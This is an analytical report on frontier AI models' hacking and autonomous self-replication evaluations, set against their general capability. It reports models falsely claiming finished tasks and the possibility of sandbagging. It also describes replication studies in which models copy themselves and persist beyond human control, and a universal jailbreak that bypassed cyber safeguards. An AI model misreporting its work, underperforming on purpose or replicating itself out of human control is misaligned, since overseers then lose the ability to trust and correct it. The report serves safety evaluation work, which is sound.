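In June, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's hacking skill was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but both lie above zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, simulated network attacks and a test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money.

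These estimates depend heavily on the method. *How good is Mythos?* pooled hacking evaluations more roughly and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Even at the 90th percentile, Mythos Preview's lead was 2.6 months, less than the lower end of Epoch AI's interval. The choice of tests may explain the difference. Epoch AI notes that early comparisons often used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, and that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one its partners received in April. Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the April version because it includes harder tests, but the gap between the two analyses is a reason to treat "7 months" as very approximate.

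### The British cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated company networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

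AISI then received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives these results for full completion:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The samples are small. If two models were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, those successes would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly more than a third of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely.

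AISI is independent of Anthropic, so its results confirm that the model's skill was not just marketing. They are a weaker check on the Cyber ECI because it includes AISI's tests. But Epoch AI could not include the Cooling Tower completions because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

The networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. By the end of the year, AISI had a harder range called Zero Energy, with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A mistake in the network's setup made the attack easier than AISI had intended, and there was still no human defence team. But all three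 are general-purpose models from one developer, so Anthropic was not alone in seeing hacking skill rise suddenly from one model to the next.

Results on CyScenarioBench, which also tests complete attacks, follow the same pattern. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the company that built the benchmark, reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Two companies produced such jumps within months of each other, which fits the by-product view, but both may also have trained their models on security tasks.

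### Whether the model was as far ahead in general

If Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead on general capability, its hacking skill was roughly what its general score predicted. If its general capability was only average for its date, something else made it unusually good at hacking.

Subtracting a model's general ECI from its Cyber ECI looks like the obvious way to find out, but the scales limit what this difference can show, because Epoch AI fixes every index to the same two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). If R is a model's raw score before this adjustment, its published score is

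130 + 20 × (R − R for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (R for GPT-5 − R for Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

The two indexes are therefore always equal for those two models. Even if hacking skill had grown twice as fast as general capability from one model to the other, both indexes would rise by exactly 20 points, so comparing their slopes cannot show which grew faster over the long run. A sudden departure from the trend remains visible, because the adjustment stretches or shrinks the whole line evenly.

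The difference is also uncertain. If both scores have intervals of about 3 points either side, as the general score of Claude Opus 5 does, and their errors are independent, the difference has an interval of about √(3² + 3²), or 4 points either side. Differences of two or three points therefore mean very little. At 14 points a year, 4 points is between three and four months of progress.

Comparing leads in months avoids the problem with the units. A lead in months is the number of points above the trend divided by the number of points the trend gains each month, and stretching the scale changes both equally. For general capability, the most detailed evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the system card, Anthropic's best models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as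 fast as before, depending on which of several possible turning points is used for the comparison. The estimate for Mythos Preview has large error bars because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a more useful figure from Anthropic's later statement on Claude Opus 4.7. The trend through Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at that rate (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 is 1 point above the trend, within the normal variation.

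| What the measure covers | Model | Lead over trend | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Cyber ECI | Mythos Preview | 7 months | 3 to 13 months (90% interval) |
| Hacking, Cyber ECI | GPT-5.5 | 3 months | 1 to 5 months (90% interval) |
| Hacking, *How good is Mythos?* | Mythos Preview | 0.75 months | 2.6 months at the 90th percentile |
| Hacking, *How good is Mythos?* | GPT-5.5 | 1.36 months | 4.8 months at the 90th percentile |
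| General, Anthropic's index | Mythos Preview | about 5 months | large error bars |
| General, Anthropic's index | Opus 4.7 | about 1 month | within normal variation |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that most of the jump in hacking was part of a general jump. The general lead of five months is close to the hacking lead of seven months and well inside the interval for hacking.

But the two leads have different baselines. Anthropic's index compares the model with earlier Claude models, while the Cyber ECI trend also covers other companies' models. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's results to Epoch AI's scale and, according to *Claude Mythos #3*, found no acceleration across the industry. Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead. If Naam is right, the model's general lead over the industry's trend was small and doesn't explain most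 of its seven-month lead in hacking. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that Naam's analysis is meaningful.

Anthropic says that the choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty in its index, and that a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. If the index relies heavily on programming and security tests, it will rise when hacking skill does, and the model's "general" lead will partly reflect the same skill that the Cyber ECI measures.

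An unexplained lead in hacking might also come from a programming advantage rather than hacking practice, because exploit development is close to software engineering, where Claude models usually beat their general scores. Comparing the Cyber ECI with Epoch AI's software engineering index would test for targeted hacking practice better than comparing it with the general score.

The model clearly stood out in other areas besides hacking. The part of its hacking lead that general capability doesn't explain could be between zero and most of a year, depending on which trend and set of tests are used.

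### Evidence that would identify the cause

Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much security training Mythos Preview and its predecessors each received. It has attributed the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, but this is less helpful because those advances could include a better set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic keeps the details private. It made the statement to address whether AI models had sped up their own development.

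Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview could provide another test. They are the same model at different stages, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between companies and generations. The newer version was better at hacking. If its general performance had barely changed, the likely reason would be late training that specifically improved hacking. But Epoch AI has a Cyber ECI for the early version and no general ECI, so its data cannot show whether hacking skill and general capability rose together.

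Other developers' models may also provide evidence. If hacking exercises mainly explain the jump, a smaller open-weight model should be able to reach a similar level of hacking skill after enough practice, without matching Mythos Preview's general capability. The sceptics expect this to happen within about a year. AISI has found that open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking by less than they did in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. It warns that this does not predict whether they will match the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Catching up on hacking would support the sceptics only if the open-weight models remained clearly weaker at other tasks, since otherwise general progress could explain it.

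No developer has published a comparison of a model this size trained with and without security tasks, but Anthropic came closer to such a comparison when it later decided not to give Claude Opus 5 cyber training.

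## Claude models that were kept from cyber training

Mythos Preview improved at hacking and many other tasks at once, so its scores could not show how much of its hacking improvement came from hacking practice. In 2026, Anthropic also released models in its Opus line, which is open to all customers, after trying to limit their hacking skill or avoiding hacking exercises in training. These models should still have become better at hacking if that skill is a by-product of general skill, but should have improved only at ordinary work if it depends on targeted training.

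### The attempt with Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, soon after announcing Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, the company experimented with reducing certain cyber capabilities "differentially" during training, meaning more than the model's other abilities. It also used Opus 4.7 to test new safeguards before applying them to stronger models.

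Opus 4.7 still got better at programming despite the experiment. It scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. The table shows Opus 4.7's programming score alongside its result on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which The Decoder also reported.

| Model | Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | Hacking (AISI expert tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
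| Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 48.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 68.6% |

Opus 4.7 was ahead of GPT-5.4 at programming and slightly behind it at hacking, as expected if Anthropic had succeeded. But the hacking gap is under 4 percentage points. If each model had made 100 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Also, a lead in programming, where Claude models are usually strong, doesn't have to carry over to other skills.

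AISI's figures do not include Opus 4.6, the obvious model for comparison on the same hacking tasks, so they cannot be used to tell whether the attempt worked.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Opus 5, released in July, provides better evidence because Anthropic ran it on the same hacking tests as a weaker and a stronger model, with its production safeguards switched off. Anthropic writes in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks", and attributes any hacking skill the model has to general improvement.

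The weaker model is Opus 4.8, from May. The stronger one is Mythos 5, a restricted model from June that Anthropic rates modestly above Mythos Preview at exploit development. Its public version, Fable 5, is the same model with extra safeguards. The first four scores in the table's Mythos 5 column are for Fable 5. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 covers.

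| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80.0% | 93% |
| Long programming tasks (DeepSWE) | 59.0% | 68.8% | 69.7% | 92% |
| Expert exam questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 49.8% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 97% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 55.7% | 70.6% | 66.1% | over 100% |
| Professional health questions (HealthBench Professional) | 57.4 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 28% |
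| **Hacking:** a crash or better (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Complete exploits, about 830 targets (OSS-Fuzz) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| At least partial control (Firefox) | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Working exploits (Firefox) | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Average stages reached, out of 16 (ExploitBench) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Full code execution, out of 410 runs (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
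| Simulated attack campaigns (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

OSS-Fuzz is the only one of these tests that clearly requires the model to find a weakness itself. The model gets a piece of open-source software and a starting point, but no hint about what is wrong with it, and has to exploit what it finds as far as it can. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and in ExploitBench it gets a known weakness in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

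Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equal in general capability. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely.

Anthropic says that it deliberately gave Opus 5 no security training, whatever Opus 4.8 may have had. Yet Opus 5, released eight weeks after Opus 4.8, found weaknesses in twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets. It produced working Firefox exploits in 131 of 250 trials, up from 22, and achieved full code execution in 99 ExploitBench runs, up from 2. General improvement seems to have made the model much better at developing exploits, as well as better at finding weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with the view that hacking depends mainly on targeted training.

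Anthropic says that the hacking skill of Sonnet 5, a model from one of its less capable lines, also probably comes from general capability rather than targeted training. Sonnet 5 solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, compared with 33.7% for Opus 5, and never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench. If Anthropic's account of both models is right, the gap between their scores cannot come from different amounts of targeted training.

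### The remaining gap in exploit development

Anthropic says that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses but well behind at exploiting them. The gap is clearest in the Firefox results, where Opus 5 started an exploit nearly as often as Mythos 5 but finished it much less often. Among the trials in which a model got at least partial control of the program, Opus 4.8 went on to build a working exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

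The ECI formula gives a rough idea of whether this gap is too large to come from errors in the general scores. Rearranging it for two models that take the same test gives

C₁ − C₂ = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))] / α,

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' scores. For working Firefox exploits, with p₁ = 0.884 and p₂ = 0.524, the numerator is 1.93. The slope α for this test is unknown. With a slope of 0.1, the gap is worth about 19 points of general capability, and with a steep slope of 0.2 it is still worth almost 10.

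Opus 5 scores 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5 in general capability. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so Mythos 5 could be about 5 points ahead. Even that lead would be too small to explain the Firefox gap, unless Firefox scores rise much more steeply with general capability than scores on either of Epoch AI's two example benchmarks. Relative to Mythos 5, Opus 5 does much worse on the Firefox test than their general capability scores predict.

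On ExploitBench, the same calculation gives a gap of only 2 to 4 points, which uncertainty in the general scores could easily explain. Yet ExploitBench also tests exploit development, and it leaves more of the browser's defences switched on. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits and the other model produced 4, but these numbers are small. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20.

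Results on ExploitGym were also mixed. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task, but thezvi notes that Opus 5 fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 may therefore make better use of extra time. The scoring is less strict than on the other tests because each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended weakness.

The test may also partly explain why Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored so closely on discovery. Mythos 5.1, a stronger model that Anthropic released in September, found weaknesses in 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than either of them. All three models may have found nearly everything findable in the time allowed, in which case the test can no longer measure differences in their skill. Anthropic also cites the Firefox scores for partial control as evidence of discovery skill, but the models received the crashes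 in advance, so those scores measure the early part of exploitation.

In independent tests, AISI judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once inside them. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network from the Mythos Preview tests, in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI called comparable to Mythos 5's performance. On Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model solved the industrial range, Cooling Tower.

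These results are compatible with a real gap in exploit development. AISI builds its ranges around common failings such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker on these ranges needs to plan and apply known techniques in the right order, but may never have to write a difficult new exploit. However, CyScenarioBench also tests planning over many stages, and Mythos 5 was well ahead on it. Anthropic used only nine of the benchmark's challenges, so two or three of them could account for most of the difference.

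### Training, size and wording

If the gap between finding weaknesses and exploiting them is real, leaving out cyber training is one possible cause. Ordinary programming gives a model plenty of practice at reading code, reproducing crashes and working out what went wrong, which is most of what finding weaknesses requires. But ordinary programming almost never involves turning a crash into control of a program. A model that had practised only ordinary programming might therefore become very good at finding weaknesses but less reliable at exploiting them.

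Anthropic's own statements weaken this explanation. Targeted training can explain the gap only if Mythos 5 received some. But Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, and the cyber sections of the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mention no such training for the later Mythos models. If neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 had targeted training, something else must explain why Mythos 5 is better at writing exploits.

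The statements differ in wording. The usual training mix for the Mythos models may have included some security exercises, which Anthropic left out for Opus 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. Anthropic could still have trained it on defensive exercises, such as finding and repairing bugs, which would help it more with discovering bugs than with exploiting them.

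The models probably also differ in size. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts that avoiding cyber training is part of the explanation but suspects that size is also key, because a larger model may gain more on the hardest tasks than on everyday ones. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests but does not prove that it is smaller.

A small advantage in reliability at each step would be enough to produce the gap between overall success rates of 52.4% and 88.4%. If a Firefox exploit takes ten steps, those rates correspond to 93.7% and 98.8% per step. Such a difference might barely show up in tests with shorter tasks or tasks that tolerate more errors.

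If size matters in this way, Mythos 5 should also lead on some difficult tests unrelated to hacking. HealthBench Professional may be an example. Opus 5 closed only 28% of the gap there, less than on any of the hacking measures, and a lack of hacking exercises wouldn't explain that. A result on one benchmark out of many could be due to chance, but it shows that two models with equal general scores can differ considerably in an ordinary domain too.

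Sonnet 5's results also suggest that general tests can miss something that matters for hacking. On FrontierBench, a set of hard science and engineering tasks, Sonnet 5 scored 17% in Anthropic's own runs and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. But on CyScenarioBench, Opus 4.8 solved about seven times as many challenges as Sonnet 5. This could be due to a difference in size, or to security training that Opus 4.8 had and Sonnet 5 lacked.

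Even if the lack of targeted cyber training caused the whole gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the comparison would show only the effect of leaving out that last stage of training. Opus 5 still learned from public web pages, which contain a great deal about computer security, and it is an excellent programmer. The comparison does not show what would happen if a developer removed that knowledge, or how quickly someone able to retrain Opus 5 might bring it up to Mythos 5's level.

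### Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

The gap in exploit development appeared again in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports recalculated index scores of 162.0 for Mythos 5.1 and 160.7 for Opus 5, which is no meaningful difference. But Mythos 5.1 produced working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials, and Opus 5 did so in 52.4%. Mythos 5.1 also achieved complete exploits on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5, and full code execution in 222 ExploitBench runs, compared with 99. The ExploitBench gap is now large too, so the evidence that Opus 5 is weaker at exploit development does not rest on one browser test.

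The gap had closed three weeks later, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Opus 5.5 had also caught up in general capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

The interpretation of this result depends on how Anthropic trained Opus 5.5, and Anthropic does not state in its summary of the cyber results whether it continued to avoid cyber tasks. If it did, general progress was enough to close the gap in exploit development, and leaving out cyber training only delayed the skill until an Opus model reached Mythos 5's hacking level, fifteen weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5. If Anthropic instead resumed training on security exercises, the rapid catch-up would support the view that Opus 5 lagged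 because it lacked targeted training.

Opus 5.5 also weakens the case that only a model of Mythos's size can write exploits this well. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, which makes it less likely that Opus 5.5 is much larger than Opus 5. The lower cost doesn't show that it is smaller, because part of the saving comes from using fewer tokens.

Anthropic no longer relies on weaker cyber skills to make the Opus line safe. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that most cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September, and *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards of this kind. This suggests Anthropic expects even its less capable lines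 to have serious hacking skills, although a developer may also tighten safeguards as a precaution.

### More skill or fewer refusals

By contrast, some developers have offered special versions of their models for security work. Such a version may have had extra training in hacking, which changes the dangerous capability itself, or it may simply refuse less, which leaves the capability unchanged.

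Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards. When a classifier (a separate model that screens requests) flags a request to Fable 5.1, most of Anthropic's products pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the classifiers consistently flagged requests across its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. On the Firefox test, that would mean a success rate of around 9% for ordinary users and 98% for people with full access to the same model.

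It is also unclear whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber are more skilled at hacking than the ordinary versions or only refuse less. A fair comparison would switch off the ordinary version's safeguards, as Anthropic does in its own tests, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of skill. If the cyber version still did much better at hacking while its general performance stayed about the same, targeted training would have raised a dangerous capability separately from general capability. If the two scored about equally, the cyber version would only be more permissive. OpenAI could have offered a capable product without adding much skill, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview.

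Safeguards leave a model's cyber skills in place, so they limit the danger only while they hold. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Fable 5.1 held up better against testers from Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, who spent about 74 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from that model alone.

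Strict safeguards also reduce a model's usefulness for harmless work. On FrontierBench, which is not a hacking test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 42% of its requests and handed them to Opus 4.8. Opus 5's safeguards flagged 5%. Anthropic had allowed Opus 5 to search source code for weaknesses, which helps people defend their own software, but still blocked it from searching compiled programs, where attackers benefit more.

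## Tests of autonomous replication

Exploit development is a specialised skill, and developers can choose whether to train a model in it. Much of what a model needs for replication is more ordinary computer work, such as getting access to a computer, moving large files, installing software and fixing problems. If dangerous capabilities are by-products of general skill, replication should be one of the clearest cases, because a model that is good at everyday computer work should also be good at replication without targeted training.

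### Four component abilities

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities. A model must obtain resources (money or computing power). It must obtain its own weights (its parameters) from wherever its developer keeps them. It must copy itself to new machines and get the copies running. It must also persist there, keeping its access and avoiding human control for long periods. The institute broke each ability into parts small enough to test.

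AISI created 20 families of tasks. In different families, the model has to open an account with a cloud provider, move weights off a protected server, pass an identity check, or install copies of itself on a network so that those copies can install more. Where possible, AISI simulated the outside services involved.

AISI scored the models by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies that model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

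Pass@10 is a generous measure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

so a model reaches 50% when it succeeds in only 6.7% of single attempts. That is reasonable for a warning test, since a model trying to replicate might get many chances, but it doesn't mean that the model was reliable.

The models did best on tasks with clear interfaces, such as choosing and renting suitable machines or making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would keep running.

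The benchmark is better for ruling out replication than for showing that a model can do it. A model that fails a necessary component probably can't replicate, but one that passes every component might still fail to combine them.

### The rise since 2023

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to them.

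AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing.

In the same report, the best models' success rate on harmless software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. Replication and ordinary software skill therefore rose over roughly the same period, as expected under the by-product view. This is weak evidence for that view, because almost every score rose in those years.

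### Why a whole chain can lag and then jump

Replication, like a long attack on a network, fails if any step fails, so success on separate tasks can be a poor guide to success on the whole sequence. If a model succeeds at each of four independent steps 60% of the time, it completes the sequence in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 90%, it completes the sequence in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of attempts. Making each step one and a half times as reliable therefore makes the whole sequence about five times as reliable.

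In the ECI formula with a slope of 0.1, raising the success rate on each step from 60% to 90% takes about 18 points of general capability, or about 15 months at the recent pace. None of the steps improves suddenly. But an evaluator who tested only the complete chain, once at the beginning and once at the end, would see a model that usually fails and then one that usually succeeds.

The chain can also produce a misleading residual. If a forecaster starts from the 13% and assumes that the chain has the same slope as the separate steps, the formula predicts 47% for the later model. The actual figure is 66%, about 18 percentage points higher, even though the model received no targeted training.

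Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, measured something close to this. In their test, a model had to break into a weakly protected machine and set up a working copy of a language model on it. The copying had four steps: finding the files, transferring them, starting the copy and getting it to answer. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. Its third column shows the average share of the four steps completed per run, calculated from the published counts.

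| Model | Released | Copying steps completed | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 34% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 68% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 92% | 81% |

The average share of steps completed rose fairly evenly, while complete success rose slowly and then jumped. Unlike in the invented example, the steps did not improve together. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the files. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started answered. With Opus 4.6, 29 of 34 did. Most of the jump in complete success from 16% to 81% therefore came from improvement in one remaining weak step, getting the copies to answer. When a chain has one weak step, improving the others barely affects the overall result, while fixing the weak one can change it almost at once.

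Small models now seem to be at the stage before such a jump. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports on tests Anthropic published in October 2026 involving poorly secured consumer devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled with the full sequence. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* adds that a 9-billion-parameter model completed one step, getting a model to run, on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the study to complete the end-to-end test, which left out some security obstacles.

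Anthropic projected that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it said that no fully autonomous replicator existed yet. The date is very uncertain, because a single step that remained difficult could delay success for a long time even if models improved at all the others as projected.

### The Fudan University studies

Researchers at Fudan University reported successful self-copying well before most of these results, and with much weaker models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two open-weight models ten times each. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, running copy of itself in five trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine. Both models ranked below the leading commercial models of the time, which OpenAI and Google had judged to pose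 little risk of replication.

The group then tested 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one with only about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

These results seem to conflict with RepliBench, where stronger models still failed important tasks, but the studies used different tasks and gave the models different amounts of help.

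| Test | What the model had from the start | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Tools and a simulated setting for each task | Completing separate tasks, some involving identity checks, protected weights or lasting access |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Its own files, the software that runs it, and access to the device | A separate running copy on the same device |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Its own files and software, and credentials for a second machine | A separate running copy on the second machine |
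| Air and colleagues, 2026 | A model's files and the address of a weakly protected machine | Breaking in and getting a copy there to answer |

The Fudan models therefore never had to earn money, pass an identity check, take their weights from a guarded server or stay hidden. They did have to solve real problems, for instance noticing in the 2025 study that necessary software was missing and installing it. But the task mainly measured whether a model could install and start a complicated program, so it fully covered only one of RepliBench's four abilities. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the 2024 study, accepts that the system copied itself and adapted to errors, but argues that it did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication.

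Results from one family of models suggest that success depends heavily on the task. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials in the 2024 study. On Palisade's harder test, the newer and larger Qwen3.5 122B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19%. The lower rate presumably reflects the harder test rather than a decline in the models' ability to install software.

Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, also affects the results. Pan and colleagues' scaffolding made the models plan three steps ahead and consider what was still missing. They argue that OpenAI and Google may have underestimated their own models by using less effective scaffolding, and that outsiders cannot check this because the companies published too little detail. The argument is plausible, since the AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside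 scaffolding improved success on a software benchmark by almost 40%. In the Palisade test, Qwen3.5 122B gained full control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of those the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, never started. Where a second agent did start, Air and colleagues attribute most failures to time limits or a full context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), rather than to a lack of ability.

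Fudan's results and AISI's can both be right, because they differ mostly in the tasks tested and partly in the scaffolding. By 2024, fairly weak models could copy themselves when they were given the necessary files and access. In 2025, much stronger models still couldn't do everything they would need to replicate without that help.

Even the Palisade test leaves out a large part of replication. The Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, so they installed the weights of a Qwen model that the researchers had placed on the first machine. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore does not measure whether it could take its own weights from Anthropic. The open-weight models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6 27B spread from a single instruction through machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But each target had one deliberate weakness, no active defences and hardware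 powerful enough to run the model. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly" and points out that transferring files as large as a model's weights would be conspicuous on a company network.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A low replication score can also mean that a model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its runs on the Palisade test, and Opus 4.6 refused in 10%. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate would fall from 33% to 15%. Qwen3.5 122B refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% at the third stage, although its underlying ability was the same each time.

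Excluding refusals doesn't solve the problem, because models can avoid a task without openly refusing. In the RepliBench tests, AI Security Institute researchers saw models claim to have finished without doing anything, stop early, or skip parts that seemed unethical. This avoidance lowers scores more when a test requires completing every step in a chain. A model that avoids one step out of four can still score 75% when an evaluator tests the steps separately, but it will score zero on the whole sequence.

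Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would be harder to spot. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, and other research suggests they can do so without losing performance on harmless tasks. Researchers had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted in testing. If one did, its replication score would be much lower than its general score predicts, and the negative residual would look like a real lack of ability.

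### Ordinary agent skill or a separate ability

The 2025 Fudan study offers the most direct comparison with general capability. Across its 32 models, success at self-copying had a correlation of 0.694 with the average score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, which accounts for 48% of the variation. No model with an average of 39 or less succeeded in any trial. The true relationship is probably stronger, because ten trials give only a rough success rate and a linear correlation fits poorly when 21 of the models score zero. However, the models ranged from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, and such a wide range inflates the correlation. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces another replication benchmark, also suggests that general capabilities transfer to replication, but it cites Pan and colleagues for this claim and so doesn't support it independently.

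LiveBench's category scores also suggest that replication is not a specialized skill. The language score had a correlation of 0.709 with success and the coding score 0.695, both close to the correlation for the overall average.

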